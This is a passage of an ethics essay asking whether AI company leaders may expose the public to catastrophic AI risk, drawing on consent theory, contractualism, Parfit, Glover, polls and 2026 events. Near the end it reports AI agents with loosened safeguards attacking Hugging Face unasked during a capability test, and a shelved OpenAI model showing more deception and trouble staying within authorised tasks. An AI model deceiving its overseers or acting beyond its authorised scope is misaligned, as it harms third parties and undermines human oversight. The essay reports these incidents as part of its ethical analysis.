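A leader could usefully explain his decision without precise figures. He could say which benefits would arrive later if his company waited a year, how much safer he thinks the next model would be, and what evidence would persuade him to wait. He may have good reasons without publishing them. But if he has only ever compared building AI with never building it, he has no reason to build it now rather than next year, however large the eventual benefits.

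## Whether people may be exposed to the risk without their consent

A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is certain that the operation would help. Jones and Bostrom don't account for this kind of refusal, because they add up gains and losses across everybody. Many philosophers think that people exposed to a danger have claims of their own, which a good expected result doesn't automatically outweigh. If they are right, an AI leader could correctly predict that his work will do more good than harm on average and still wrong the people he endangers.

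### Driving and Russian roulette

Suppose a man creeps into a stranger's bedroom while she sleeps, holds a revolver to her head with one of its six chambers loaded, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. He leaves and never does it again, and she never finds out. He hasn't hurt or frightened her, yet almost everybody would say he wronged her. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be endangered as well as a right not to be harmed.

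Anyone who drives to the shops endangers other people, and a right against every risk would forbid nearly everything we do. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. In her essay "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined turning on her stove and, by a freak accident, killing her neighbour. She held that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death, though other philosophers doubt that both can be true.

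A right against high risks only would leave out some tiny risks that still seem wrong to impose. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) gives the example of a person making toast. The chance that the toaster starts a fire that kills a neighbour is perhaps one in billions, and the neighbour has no right to stop him. Yet suppose the man in the bedroom picks his revolver at random from a million, only one of which is loaded. The risk is now tiny too, but he still seems to wrong her. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* adds that nobody has found a credible way to derive a limit, and that any sensible limit would have to depend on the benefits.

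Nozick suggested that driving differs from roulette because it produces something of value and is an ordinary, important part of people's lives. AI companies clearly produce something of value. Using a chatbot is also ordinary by now, but trying to build a machine more capable than any human is not.

Smith proposes that the relevant kind of risk depends on how normal the harm would be, not how probable. Something unusual must have gone wrong if a toaster kills the neighbour, but a revolver with a bullet in it can fire without anything unusual happening. This approach could help critics of the AI companies, because they wouldn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic's own head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, so if it built one that turned against people, nobody could call that a freak accident. Those who expect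 AI to remain a normal technology would reply that a takeover is much more like the toaster death, because something unusual would have to go wrong first.

### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the right not to be endangered, but he thinks a person may be exposed to a risk if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this condition, because drivers endanger one another but all gain from being able to travel, and the same rules apply to everyone. The man with the revolver does not meet it, because he offers the sleeping stranger nothing in return for the risk.

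Hansson's condition is stricter than a test of total benefit, because it requires the system to benefit each person exposed to the risk. Someone with an incurable disease might gain a great deal from advanced AI. A farmer in a village without electricity faces the same risk of extinction but could wait many years for any benefit. AI leaders can reply that new medicines eventually reach poor countries, and that they and their own families would die in the same catastrophe.

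Sharing the danger equally is one kind of fairness, but in traffic people also impose similar risks on each other. The farmer doesn't impose a comparable risk on Sam Altman and has no part in writing the rules. Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, including who was most vulnerable to them and most responsible for addressing them. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of the AI governance company Trustible, commented in TechTarget that the main groups most vulnerable to the risks were also the least responsible. Most of the 24 risks fall far short of extinction, but the finding suggests that the people in danger depend on others to protect them.

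AI development therefore doesn't seem to meet Hansson's condition. Companies could come closer by sharing their gains widely and giving outsiders a real say in setting the limits.

### Whether anyone could reasonably reject the risk

Contractualists ask whether an action can be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time, so giving a million people a slightly better phone can't justify killing one person, however large the total pleasure.

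They disagree about how to apply this to risk, as an example from Johann Frick shows. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Any parent thinking only of their own child would probably choose the second vaccine, but about 1,000 children would then die.

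In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argued that a grave harm counts just as much even if it was unlikely to happen to any particular person. If we judge by the outcome, using the second vaccine is wrong, since each child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick and James Lenman instead judge by each person's prospects before the event. They would permit the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects.

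The disagreement matters less for extinction than for vaccines. With the second vaccine, some children will almost certainly die so that others can walk. With extinction, either everybody dies or nobody does, so no survivors benefit from a risk that killed others. The disagreement matters more if the catastrophe is an engineered disease that kills ten million people while everyone else enjoys the products of AI.

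If we judge the risk by each person's prospects, the AI companies aren't clearly in the wrong. In the earlier example, a company can launch the only superintelligent system today, with a 10% risk of killing everyone, or in ten years, with a 5% risk. If it succeeds, everyone gets 200 more years of life. A woman of 90 can expect about 180 more years if the company launches today, but she will probably die within a few years if it waits. A man of 20 can also expect about 180 more years if the company launches today, but about 200 if it waits. On average, he loses 20 years if the company launches today, while she loses more than 170 if it waits. Her complaint is much larger, and because contractualists don't add complaints together, it doesn't matter how many people are in his position.

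The young man could still reasonably reply that being killed at 20 is worse than missing an extraordinary extension of an already long life, so expected years are the wrong measure of a complaint. He could also say that the woman may accept a dangerous treatment for herself, but can't take this gamble without making him take it too. I think most contractualists would take his answer seriously, though it depends on how much weight they give to a normal lifespan. They would also want to know whether she could get the same treatment more safely.

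### Power over other people's safety

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that endangering someone takes away safe options, much as setting a trap on a path does even if nobody ever steps in it. The sleeping stranger lost the option of sleeping safely in her own bed, although she didn't know it. People who live near a dangerous factory can at least try to move away, which isn't possible with a machine that might take control of the world.

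Oberdiek concludes that risks need a justification, not that they are all forbidden. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he judges risks by the evidence and rejects Thomson's reliance on facts known only afterwards. He adds a duty to investigate with reasonable care before acting. An AI leader therefore can't plead ignorance of something a reasonable inquiry would have uncovered.

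A related objection concerns domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as being subject to someone else's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the kindness could stop at any time. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm apply the idea to risk. On this view, people have a complaint if a chief executive alone can decide how much danger they will face, even if he decides wisely.

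Giving an independent body the power to block a release would partly address the lack of consent, whereas making the models safer would not. This is one reason to welcome Amodei's proposal to give governments that power. But an American regulator would still be deciding for billions of people who have no influence over the American government.

### Why individual consent doesn't work

In medicine, informed consent means that doctors explain the risks and alternatives, and the patient is free to refuse. One patient's refusal usually doesn't stop others from having the treatment. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Altman would need the same kind of consent before risking other people's lives, but explains why medical consent is hard to extend to that case.

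Hansson's closest comparison is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Nobody could opt out of the effects. If everyone had to agree, one refusal would stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. Requiring only a majority would expose the others without their agreement. He therefore thinks it would be inappropriate to call anything less than a veto "informed consent".

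Companies can't treat customers as having consented to the risk. A student who uses a chatbot to check an essay hasn't agreed to a risk of extinction, and cancelling the subscription wouldn't make the student any safer. Nor can companies argue that everyone who understood the benefits would agree, because many people who have heard about them still refuse.

Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the whole population. He says they need it even if no catastrophe occurs, because success would disrupt the labour market and change every part of society. He asks for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

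Voters who worry about AI may not vote on that basis. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. About 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People may give such answers without believing them, or may see nothing on the ballot that would help. Either way, an election decided by other issues is weak evidence of whether voters accept the risk.

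Even an election fought entirely over AI would not obtain consent from everyone at risk. Australians can't vote in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and children can't vote in national elections anywhere. The result would also have to bind the companies, or they could ignore it. Still, democracies build airports and power stations over the objections of some citizens, and most people accept this if the process was fair and the losers can try again. A risk of extinction is harder to justify this way because extinction would leave nobody to reverse the decision.

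### How much risk people say they would accept

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 933 Australians. Its technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). According to Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

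These answers are far more cautious than Bostrom's simplest calculation, in which 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33%. The respondents may have cared about their children or humanity's future as well as their own lifespan, or doubted that the benefits would arrive. The question about delay seems to have mentioned only the gain in safety. Fewer people might have supported delay if they had been reminded that some of them would die waiting for a cure.

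Noetel's headline comparison is less useful. He reports that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and that expert forecasts imply a risk at least 4,000 times higher. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times higher means about 600,000 expected deaths a year. But respondents could ask for the safety of an airliner without giving anything up, whereas the questions about climate change and delay involved a trade-off.

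American security professionals disagreed more. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people between April and July 2026, most of whom had worked for the US government. They asked what chance of a catastrophe society should tolerate for the sake of the economic and strategic advantages that come with leading in AI. The answers were as follows:

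- 35% set the limit below 1%.
- 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more.
- 24% were too uncertain to give a limit.

The researchers then compared these limits with the respondents' own estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the results, defines a catastrophe as at least ten million deaths and reports that a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above what they would tolerate. The majority was 61%, counting only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Fewer than half of them (45%) clearly thought the risk was too high, placing it in a higher range than their limit, while another 16% placed it in the same range.

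The researchers also recruited through professional networks and acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people already interested in AI policy. The survey therefore can't show what security professionals in general think, but it does show that people who value American leadership in AI, and know something about the dangers, disagree widely about how much risk that leadership is worth.

Later polls asked about the pace of development rather than a percentage. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults published on 30 September, found that 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for American companies, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. Only 24% had a lot of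 or some trust in AI company leaders. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

None of this means that the public rejects all AI. But a leader who believes that his company adds even one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe has no basis for assuming that the public would consent to that added risk.

### The risks of not building AI

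Defenders of AI development can reply that people didn't consent to the alternative either. Nobody chose to live with cancer, ageing, pandemics or the threat of nuclear war. Aaronson is willing to accept a 2% risk of extinction partly because, as Häggström explains it, he believes that many other things threaten to destroy humanity and that AI might save us from them. If a company delays a better model and a pandemic kills people whom the model could have saved, those people never agreed to the delay.

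One answer is that creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one. A company that doesn't build a superintelligence hasn't given anybody cancer, whereas a company that builds one and loses control of it has killed people who would otherwise have lived. Philosophers who judge actions purely by their results reject this distinction. It also offers less support for a government ban, because a government that forbids a promising treatment actively prevents patients from getting it.

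The reply does show that nobody can insist on a veto, because any decision will expose some people to a risk they would have refused. If the young man in the earlier example could forbid the launch, the old woman could equally forbid the delay, and no course of action would be permissible.

But this is an argument for deciding together, and it gives the company's chief executive no special authority. The old woman has a serious complaint if others make her wait without a good reason. She could bring it to a legislature or a regulator, where the young man could answer her. He has no chance to answer if the chief executive launches the system on her behalf.

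## The argument that someone worse would build it anyway

A leader accused of gambling with other people's lives can reply that closing his company would put everyone in more danger, because others would build the same technology, perhaps less carefully. This is the replacement argument, the claim that doing something dangerous is permissible because someone else would otherwise do it. If the argument succeeds, the company reduces the overall risk and the charge of recklessness fails.

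The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more safely than whoever would otherwise lead the field.
3. Taking part gives us influence over other companies and governments.
4. Therefore our taking part lowers the risk of catastrophe.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true. A new company might be the most careful developer and still make the world more dangerous, because its rivals hurry to stay ahead of it. People who make this argument also have to show that the company's care and influence outweigh that effect.

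The first premise is also ambiguous. "Somebody will build it" may mean that somebody will build it eventually, or just as soon as the company would. If the technology would arrive a year later without the company, the company's involvement leaves safety researchers one year less to work.

### How distrust produced four companies

Häggström summarises the history of the leading companies as a series of reactions to one another. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, and Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind. Some former OpenAI staff then started Anthropic in 2021 because they distrusted OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 for the same reason.

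Altman made almost exactly this argument before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

The distrust had some basis. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes an account of a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Anyone who heard that conversation might reasonably have wanted another company to build advanced AI first.

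But the same reasoning justified every new company, and each one gave the others another competitor to worry about. The founders can't all have been right that their own company was the safest.

Musk later gave a cruder version of the argument. In June 2025 he said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI until he realised that it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This relies only on the first premise, because Musk did not say in those remarks that his taking part would make anyone safer.

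### Glover's weapons scientist and Williams's chemist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover's first worry is that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody else would always have been willing to do it.

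Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the obvious reply, which is to ask what would happen if everybody behaved like the scientist. He rejects it because a fair description of the scientist's choice has to mention that an equally qualified person would replace him. The question is then what would happen if everyone accepted such jobs when refusing would change nothing, and the answer is that nothing would change. If we leave out such facts, we may get disastrous advice, such as telling one country to disarm while its enemies keep their weapons.

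Glover prefers to look for consequences that the scientist has overlooked. If the scientist refuses the job, he can do useful research instead, which the person who takes it might not have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, years of pretending may make him dishonest elsewhere in his life. These effects usually count against taking the job, but Glover admits they won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

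Unlike that obscure scientist, AI leaders are famous, have other options, and set an example that thousands of talented people follow. If the head of a leading company resigned because the work was too dangerous, his resignation would probably influence other researchers and politicians, and he gives up that influence by staying.

Bernard Williams's chemist, George, has a better excuse. As the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* tells it, George is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research "with greater zeal". A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams doubts that this is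 right. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

However that dispute is settled, George's case differs from an AI company founder's. The laboratory has one vacancy, and by filling it George would keep a zealot out. Amodei and his colleagues did not take anyone's place when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. OpenAI carried on, so the world had one more company building powerful AI. George could also do some good by doing his job badly, while an AI company has to be very good at building powerful models to influence the others.

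The comparison fits an individual employee better. If OpenAI is going to hire somebody to run a safety team anyway, a careful applicant who takes the job may well keep out a careless one.

### Parfit on people who do harm together

In section 4's example, three companies each added half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, but together they added ten. Each leader could truthfully say that his company made little difference. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains why this doesn't clear any of them. An act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

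In one of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills the man painlessly. If Y had held back, the man would have died of the poison, and if X had held back, Y would have killed him anyway. Neither made a difference to whether the man died, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit says they harmed him together, because he would have lived if both had acted differently.

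Parfit then changes the story so that, after X poisons the man, Y can save another person's life by doing something that will also kill the dying man painlessly. Y would never have done this if X had not poisoned the man. Parfit thinks that Y acts rightly and that X is the real murderer.

Defenders of Anthropic would compare it to Y in the second story. They would say that other companies have already put humanity in danger, and that Anthropic does what it can for the people who might still be saved. This comparison is fair only if Anthropic's work makes people safer and Anthropic would stop building dangerous systems once its rivals did. A company that would keep going even if every rival stopped is like Y in the first story. It can't excuse itself by pointing to the others, because it is doing the same thing to the same people for its own reasons.

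Glover gives an example that applies to the companies' smaller contributions. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to a whole lunch. By the same reasoning, if a dozen companies each shorten their rivals' safety testing by an unnoticeable amount, each is responsible for part of the total reduction.

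Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) thinks probabilistic risk assessment handles tiny effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's approach does. Such an assessment can also test the replacement argument directly, because that argument includes a claim about probabilities.

### A numerical test

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a new company. If the company enters, it has a 30% chance of leading the field, in which case its care cuts the risk to 15%. In the other 70% of cases it doesn't lead, and the extra competition raises the risk to 23%.

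risk with the company = 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 23% = 4.5% + 16.1% = 20.6%

The company adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk, even though it is more careful than its rivals and would make the world safer if it led. If the catastrophe is extinction, the added risk comes to 48 million expected deaths.

Fairly small changes to any of the three inputs would reverse the result. The table changes one input at a time.

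| Input | Value in the example | The company lowers the risk if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company leads | 30% | above 37.5% |
| Risk if it leads | 15% | below 13% |
| Risk if it doesn't lead | 23% | below about 22.1% |

A founder who puts his chance of leading at 50% will calculate a total risk of 19% and conclude that he is making the world safer, but if his real chance is 30%, he is making it more dangerous. Founders are prone to this mistake because, as *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out, they tend to overestimate their chances of success. The mistake would make him negligent at most, not reckless.

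The companies' chances of leading can't add up to more than 100%, so on these numbers at most two companies can have the 37.5% chance that each would need. If the heads of four companies all believe that their own company meets that threshold, at least two of them are wrong.

The argument can still work if the company influences its rivals. Suppose it still has a 30% chance of leading, but when it doesn't lead, its published research and example make rivals more careful, which lowers the risk in those cases from 23% to 22%. The total risk falls to 19.9%, so the company has made the world very slightly safer.

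The evidence about the facts this argument depends on is poor. Nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic, and any comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would have done instead. Some might have worked at OpenAI and made it more careful, or helped it move faster.

Anthropic is now one of the leading AI companies, so its chance of taking the lead turned out to be respectable. It is less clear how much its lead would improve safety, because its own head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to the race between them. His testimony suggests that competition does real harm, but we can't tell from it whether that harm amounts to one percentage point or ten.

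Competition can also make a careful company less careful. Some early investors seem to have got the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and the company did take costly steps to hold back, but it later abandoned that restraint. A founder who judges the benefit of leading by how careful his company is at the start may overestimate it, because the company will have to compete for years before it leads.

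### Carlsmith's defence of joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most candid defence by an insider in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying how AI might destroy humanity, and was about to join Anthropic to work on the character of its model, Claude.

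Carlsmith concedes nearly everything critics say. He thinks the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in that. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify building superintelligence, even for someone who cares only about people alive today, because those people would probably be better off waiting a few years. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else might build it instead.

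He nevertheless believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study the most advanced models and publish what it finds, show other companies how to test for danger, and tell governments what to expect, with more authority than outsiders have. He thinks these opportunities outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

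Carlsmith also separates his own decision from the company's. He thinks a particular employee could do good at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good overall. This is George's situation again, and it is the most convincing part of Carlsmith's defence. But it doesn't help a chief executive, who has to answer for the whole company.

The defence depends on Anthropic using its position well even when doing so loses it money, and Carlsmith is wary of hopes that rely on the company severely damaging its own business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

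Anthropic's record of using its influence is mixed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic used arguments against heavy-handed rules to resist even SB 1047, a California safety bill he considered remarkably restrained. But after legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the state's governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

One reader of Carlsmith's post thought it read like a complete case against working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion. The reader suggested that Carlsmith could work toward an international treaty instead. Carlsmith answered that a slowdown would only provide more time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. That is a good reason to do safety research, but it is not obviously a reason to build the most powerful models.

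On the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, another reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his work might one day lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had said he would try to make sure he could afford for the shares to lose their value. The worry applies much more strongly to founders, who have far more to lose if they decide that the replacement argument no longer holds.

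Carlsmith's candour also shows how demanding the argument is. It is weaker than it looks when a leader uses it only to explain why his company exists, because it must also justify each decision to continue, and the facts it depends on change. A company that was right to enter when it had a 40% chance of leading may be wrong to stay once that chance has fallen to 20%.

### The appeal to China

In Washington, the competitor that matters most is China. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. If China pulled ahead, he said, "then nothing else matters". In June, he had already called this America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

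A Chinese lead might be very bad for people who value political freedom. In April, Bessent put America's lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. If he was right, the United States could not stop alone for a year and expect to stay ahead.

But this is a poor defence for any one company. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with China, and some of Anthropic's staff would probably join them. The company's leader would have to show that America would lose its lead without him, and say which catastrophe he is trying to prevent. A Chinese victory could make a worldwide dictatorship more likely, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one built in America could kill everyone as easily as one built in China.

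Häggström observes that China's leaders are unlikely to be any keener than America's to destroy the world. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reported from that May's US-China summit in Beijing that the two countries planned a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Agreeing to keep AI away from terrorists is much easier than agreeing to slow down, because neither government has to give up its position. Still, the talks weaken the claim that China won't cooperate on anything.

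*Making Sense of the Death Race* adds that OpenAI's founders did not give China as their reason when they started. A reason adopted late can still be good, but people who really feared both a Chinese and an American superintelligence would at least suggest a treaty. Amodei has suggested a more limited step, denying authoritarian countries advanced chips. If that would give democracies more time, as he thinks, China is not a reason for American companies to go as fast as they can.

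### How belief in a race helps to create one

Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote after joining Anthropic, that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each hunter does better by cooperating to catch a stag if he trusts the others to do the same, and by chasing a hare if he expects them to wander off.

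He gives an example with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the risk of extinction is 50%. If the other country builds it first, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%. Racing can lower the risk by up to 10 points if you are sure the other side is racing, but it raises the risk by 40 points if you are sure the other side isn't.

These figures also show how confident a leader needs to be. Suppose he is certain to win if he races, so that racing means a 50% risk. If he holds back, and *q* is the probability that the other side races, the risk is

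60% × *q* + 10% × (1 − *q*)

This exceeds 50% only if *q* is above 80%. A leader who thinks there is a 70% chance that his rival will race therefore reduces the risk of extinction by holding back, even though he expects to lose. If he might lose even by racing, he needs to be even surer that his rival will race. A leader who also cares a great deal about which country ends up in charge might race at a lower probability.

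In a stag hunt, players who expect others not to cooperate can end up causing that outcome. If American leaders keep announcing that China will never slow down, Chinese leaders have good reason to think that America won't either. Glover calls this kind of process a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which people sell because others are selling. A leader who tells investors and ministers that the race is unstoppable can therefore make it harder to stop. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Amodei affirmed his own commitment to racing by saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless.

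Carlsmith acknowledges that some competitors would race whatever anyone else did, because they don't believe in the danger. He therefore rejects the argument that Anthropic should stop because it would want everyone to stop. He argues that its example would not move people who think there is nothing to fear. This is a fair reply to the demand that Anthropic close tomorrow, but a weaker one to the complaint that its leaders do too little to change the situation. Parfit argues that someone who makes the best choice available to him alone may still fail to do what he ought. If his group could have done better by acting together, and he could have persuaded the others to do so, he should have.

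Persuading other developers to slow down might be very hard. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* points out that people in the field put enormous effort into enormous technical problems, and asks why they treat political problems as a reason to give up. Slowing down may be no harder than building a safe system capable of taking over the world before anybody else builds a dangerous one. This leaves open whether the companies' offers to slow down together are serious enough to count in their favour.

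### Choosing the lesser evil in law

American criminal law has a defence that resembles the replacement argument. Under the "choice of evils" defence in section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a person may do something that would otherwise be a crime if he believes it is necessary to avoid a greater harm. An ambulance driver may go through a red light, and climbers lost in a storm may break into a cabin. As with recklessness, the person's beliefs about the facts count, but the court decides which harm is greater.

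A leader who relied on this defence would have to explain why he needed to build frontier models to reduce the danger. If he could have done as much good by researching safety without them, building them was unnecessary.

The Code also limits the defence for people who helped to create the emergency. Suppose a man burns rubbish on a windy day, knowing that the fire may spread. When it does, he burns his neighbour's barn to stop it reaching the village. He may have been right to burn the barn, but because he recklessly caused the emergency, he can't use the defence against a charge that requires only recklessness. The same applies if he was reckless in judging that he had to burn the barn.

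That limit could be a problem for the AI companies. Their leaders say a race forces them to keep building, but they helped start that race or joined it later. If founding a company was a reasonable attempt to make AI safer, its founder was not reckless in creating the emergency and the limit doesn't apply. If he knew that adding another competitor would probably make things worse, he can't use the competition as an excuse. A leader who has never seriously examined whether his company makes the world safer may also have been reckless in judging that building was necessary.

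Leaders might instead say they are no worse than anyone else in the business. The classic answer is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a civil case about two tugs. In March 1928 the tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast of the United States when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither crew had a working radio receiver. Most tug owners didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new safety devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

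The tugs' owners were negligent, which is easier to prove than recklessness. But Hand's reasoning also bears on what counts as a gross departure from acceptable conduct. If every frontier AI company takes the same risk, that shows what is normal in their industry, and a court or the public can still decide that the industry's standard is far too low. It also would not have helped the tugs' owners to prove that another company, also without radios, would have towed the barges if they had refused.

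## Whether safety measures and offers to slow down answer the accusation

Even if an industry's habits don't decide what is acceptable, a leader can point to what his own company does to prevent a disaster. The frontier AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities. In 2026 some of them also let outsiders inspect their work and called for the whole industry to slow down. A leader who didn't care about the danger would be unlikely to take these steps.

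But a person can be reckless without being indifferent, and precautions are usually evidence that he knew about the risk. Precautions do help a leader's defence by reducing the danger, so that he has to justify only the risk that remains.

Suppose a company would add 4 percentage points to the risk of extinction if it took no precautions, and its safety work cuts this to 1 point. That still means 80 million expected deaths. Suppose another six months of testing would halve the remaining risk. A leader who skips the testing has to explain why saving six months justifies 40 million expected deaths, and the risk he has already removed doesn't justify it.

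Precautions could remove a leader's awareness of a substantial risk if he honestly believes they have made the risk negligible. If he is wrong, he is at most negligent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes fairly close to this position. He argues that developers' choices determine the size of the risk, so building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says the right choices can make the risk "very small", though never zero, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

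However, Amodei gives no figure for "very small", and he is describing what good choices could achieve, not what Anthropic has achieved. In the same essay, he calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that all will go well if everyone does their job. Amodei's view also increases his own responsibility. If the odds depend on what developers do, a leader can't treat a 25% chance of disaster as outside their control.

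### What the companies did in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software weaknesses. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that roughly 700 agents took part and that no catastrophic harm resulted. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to find the limits of their abilities, so the harm came from something the company did as a precaution. Testing models for dangerous abilities is sensible, but the test has to be safe too. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack.

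In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it also showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision is strong evidence in OpenAI's favour. Giving up a release costs money and may send customers to a rival, so a company that ran safety tests only for show would probably have released the model.

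There is less reassurance about the models OpenAI uses internally. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a research model the company had never released. Keeping a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but the model can still do harm inside the company or escape from a test.

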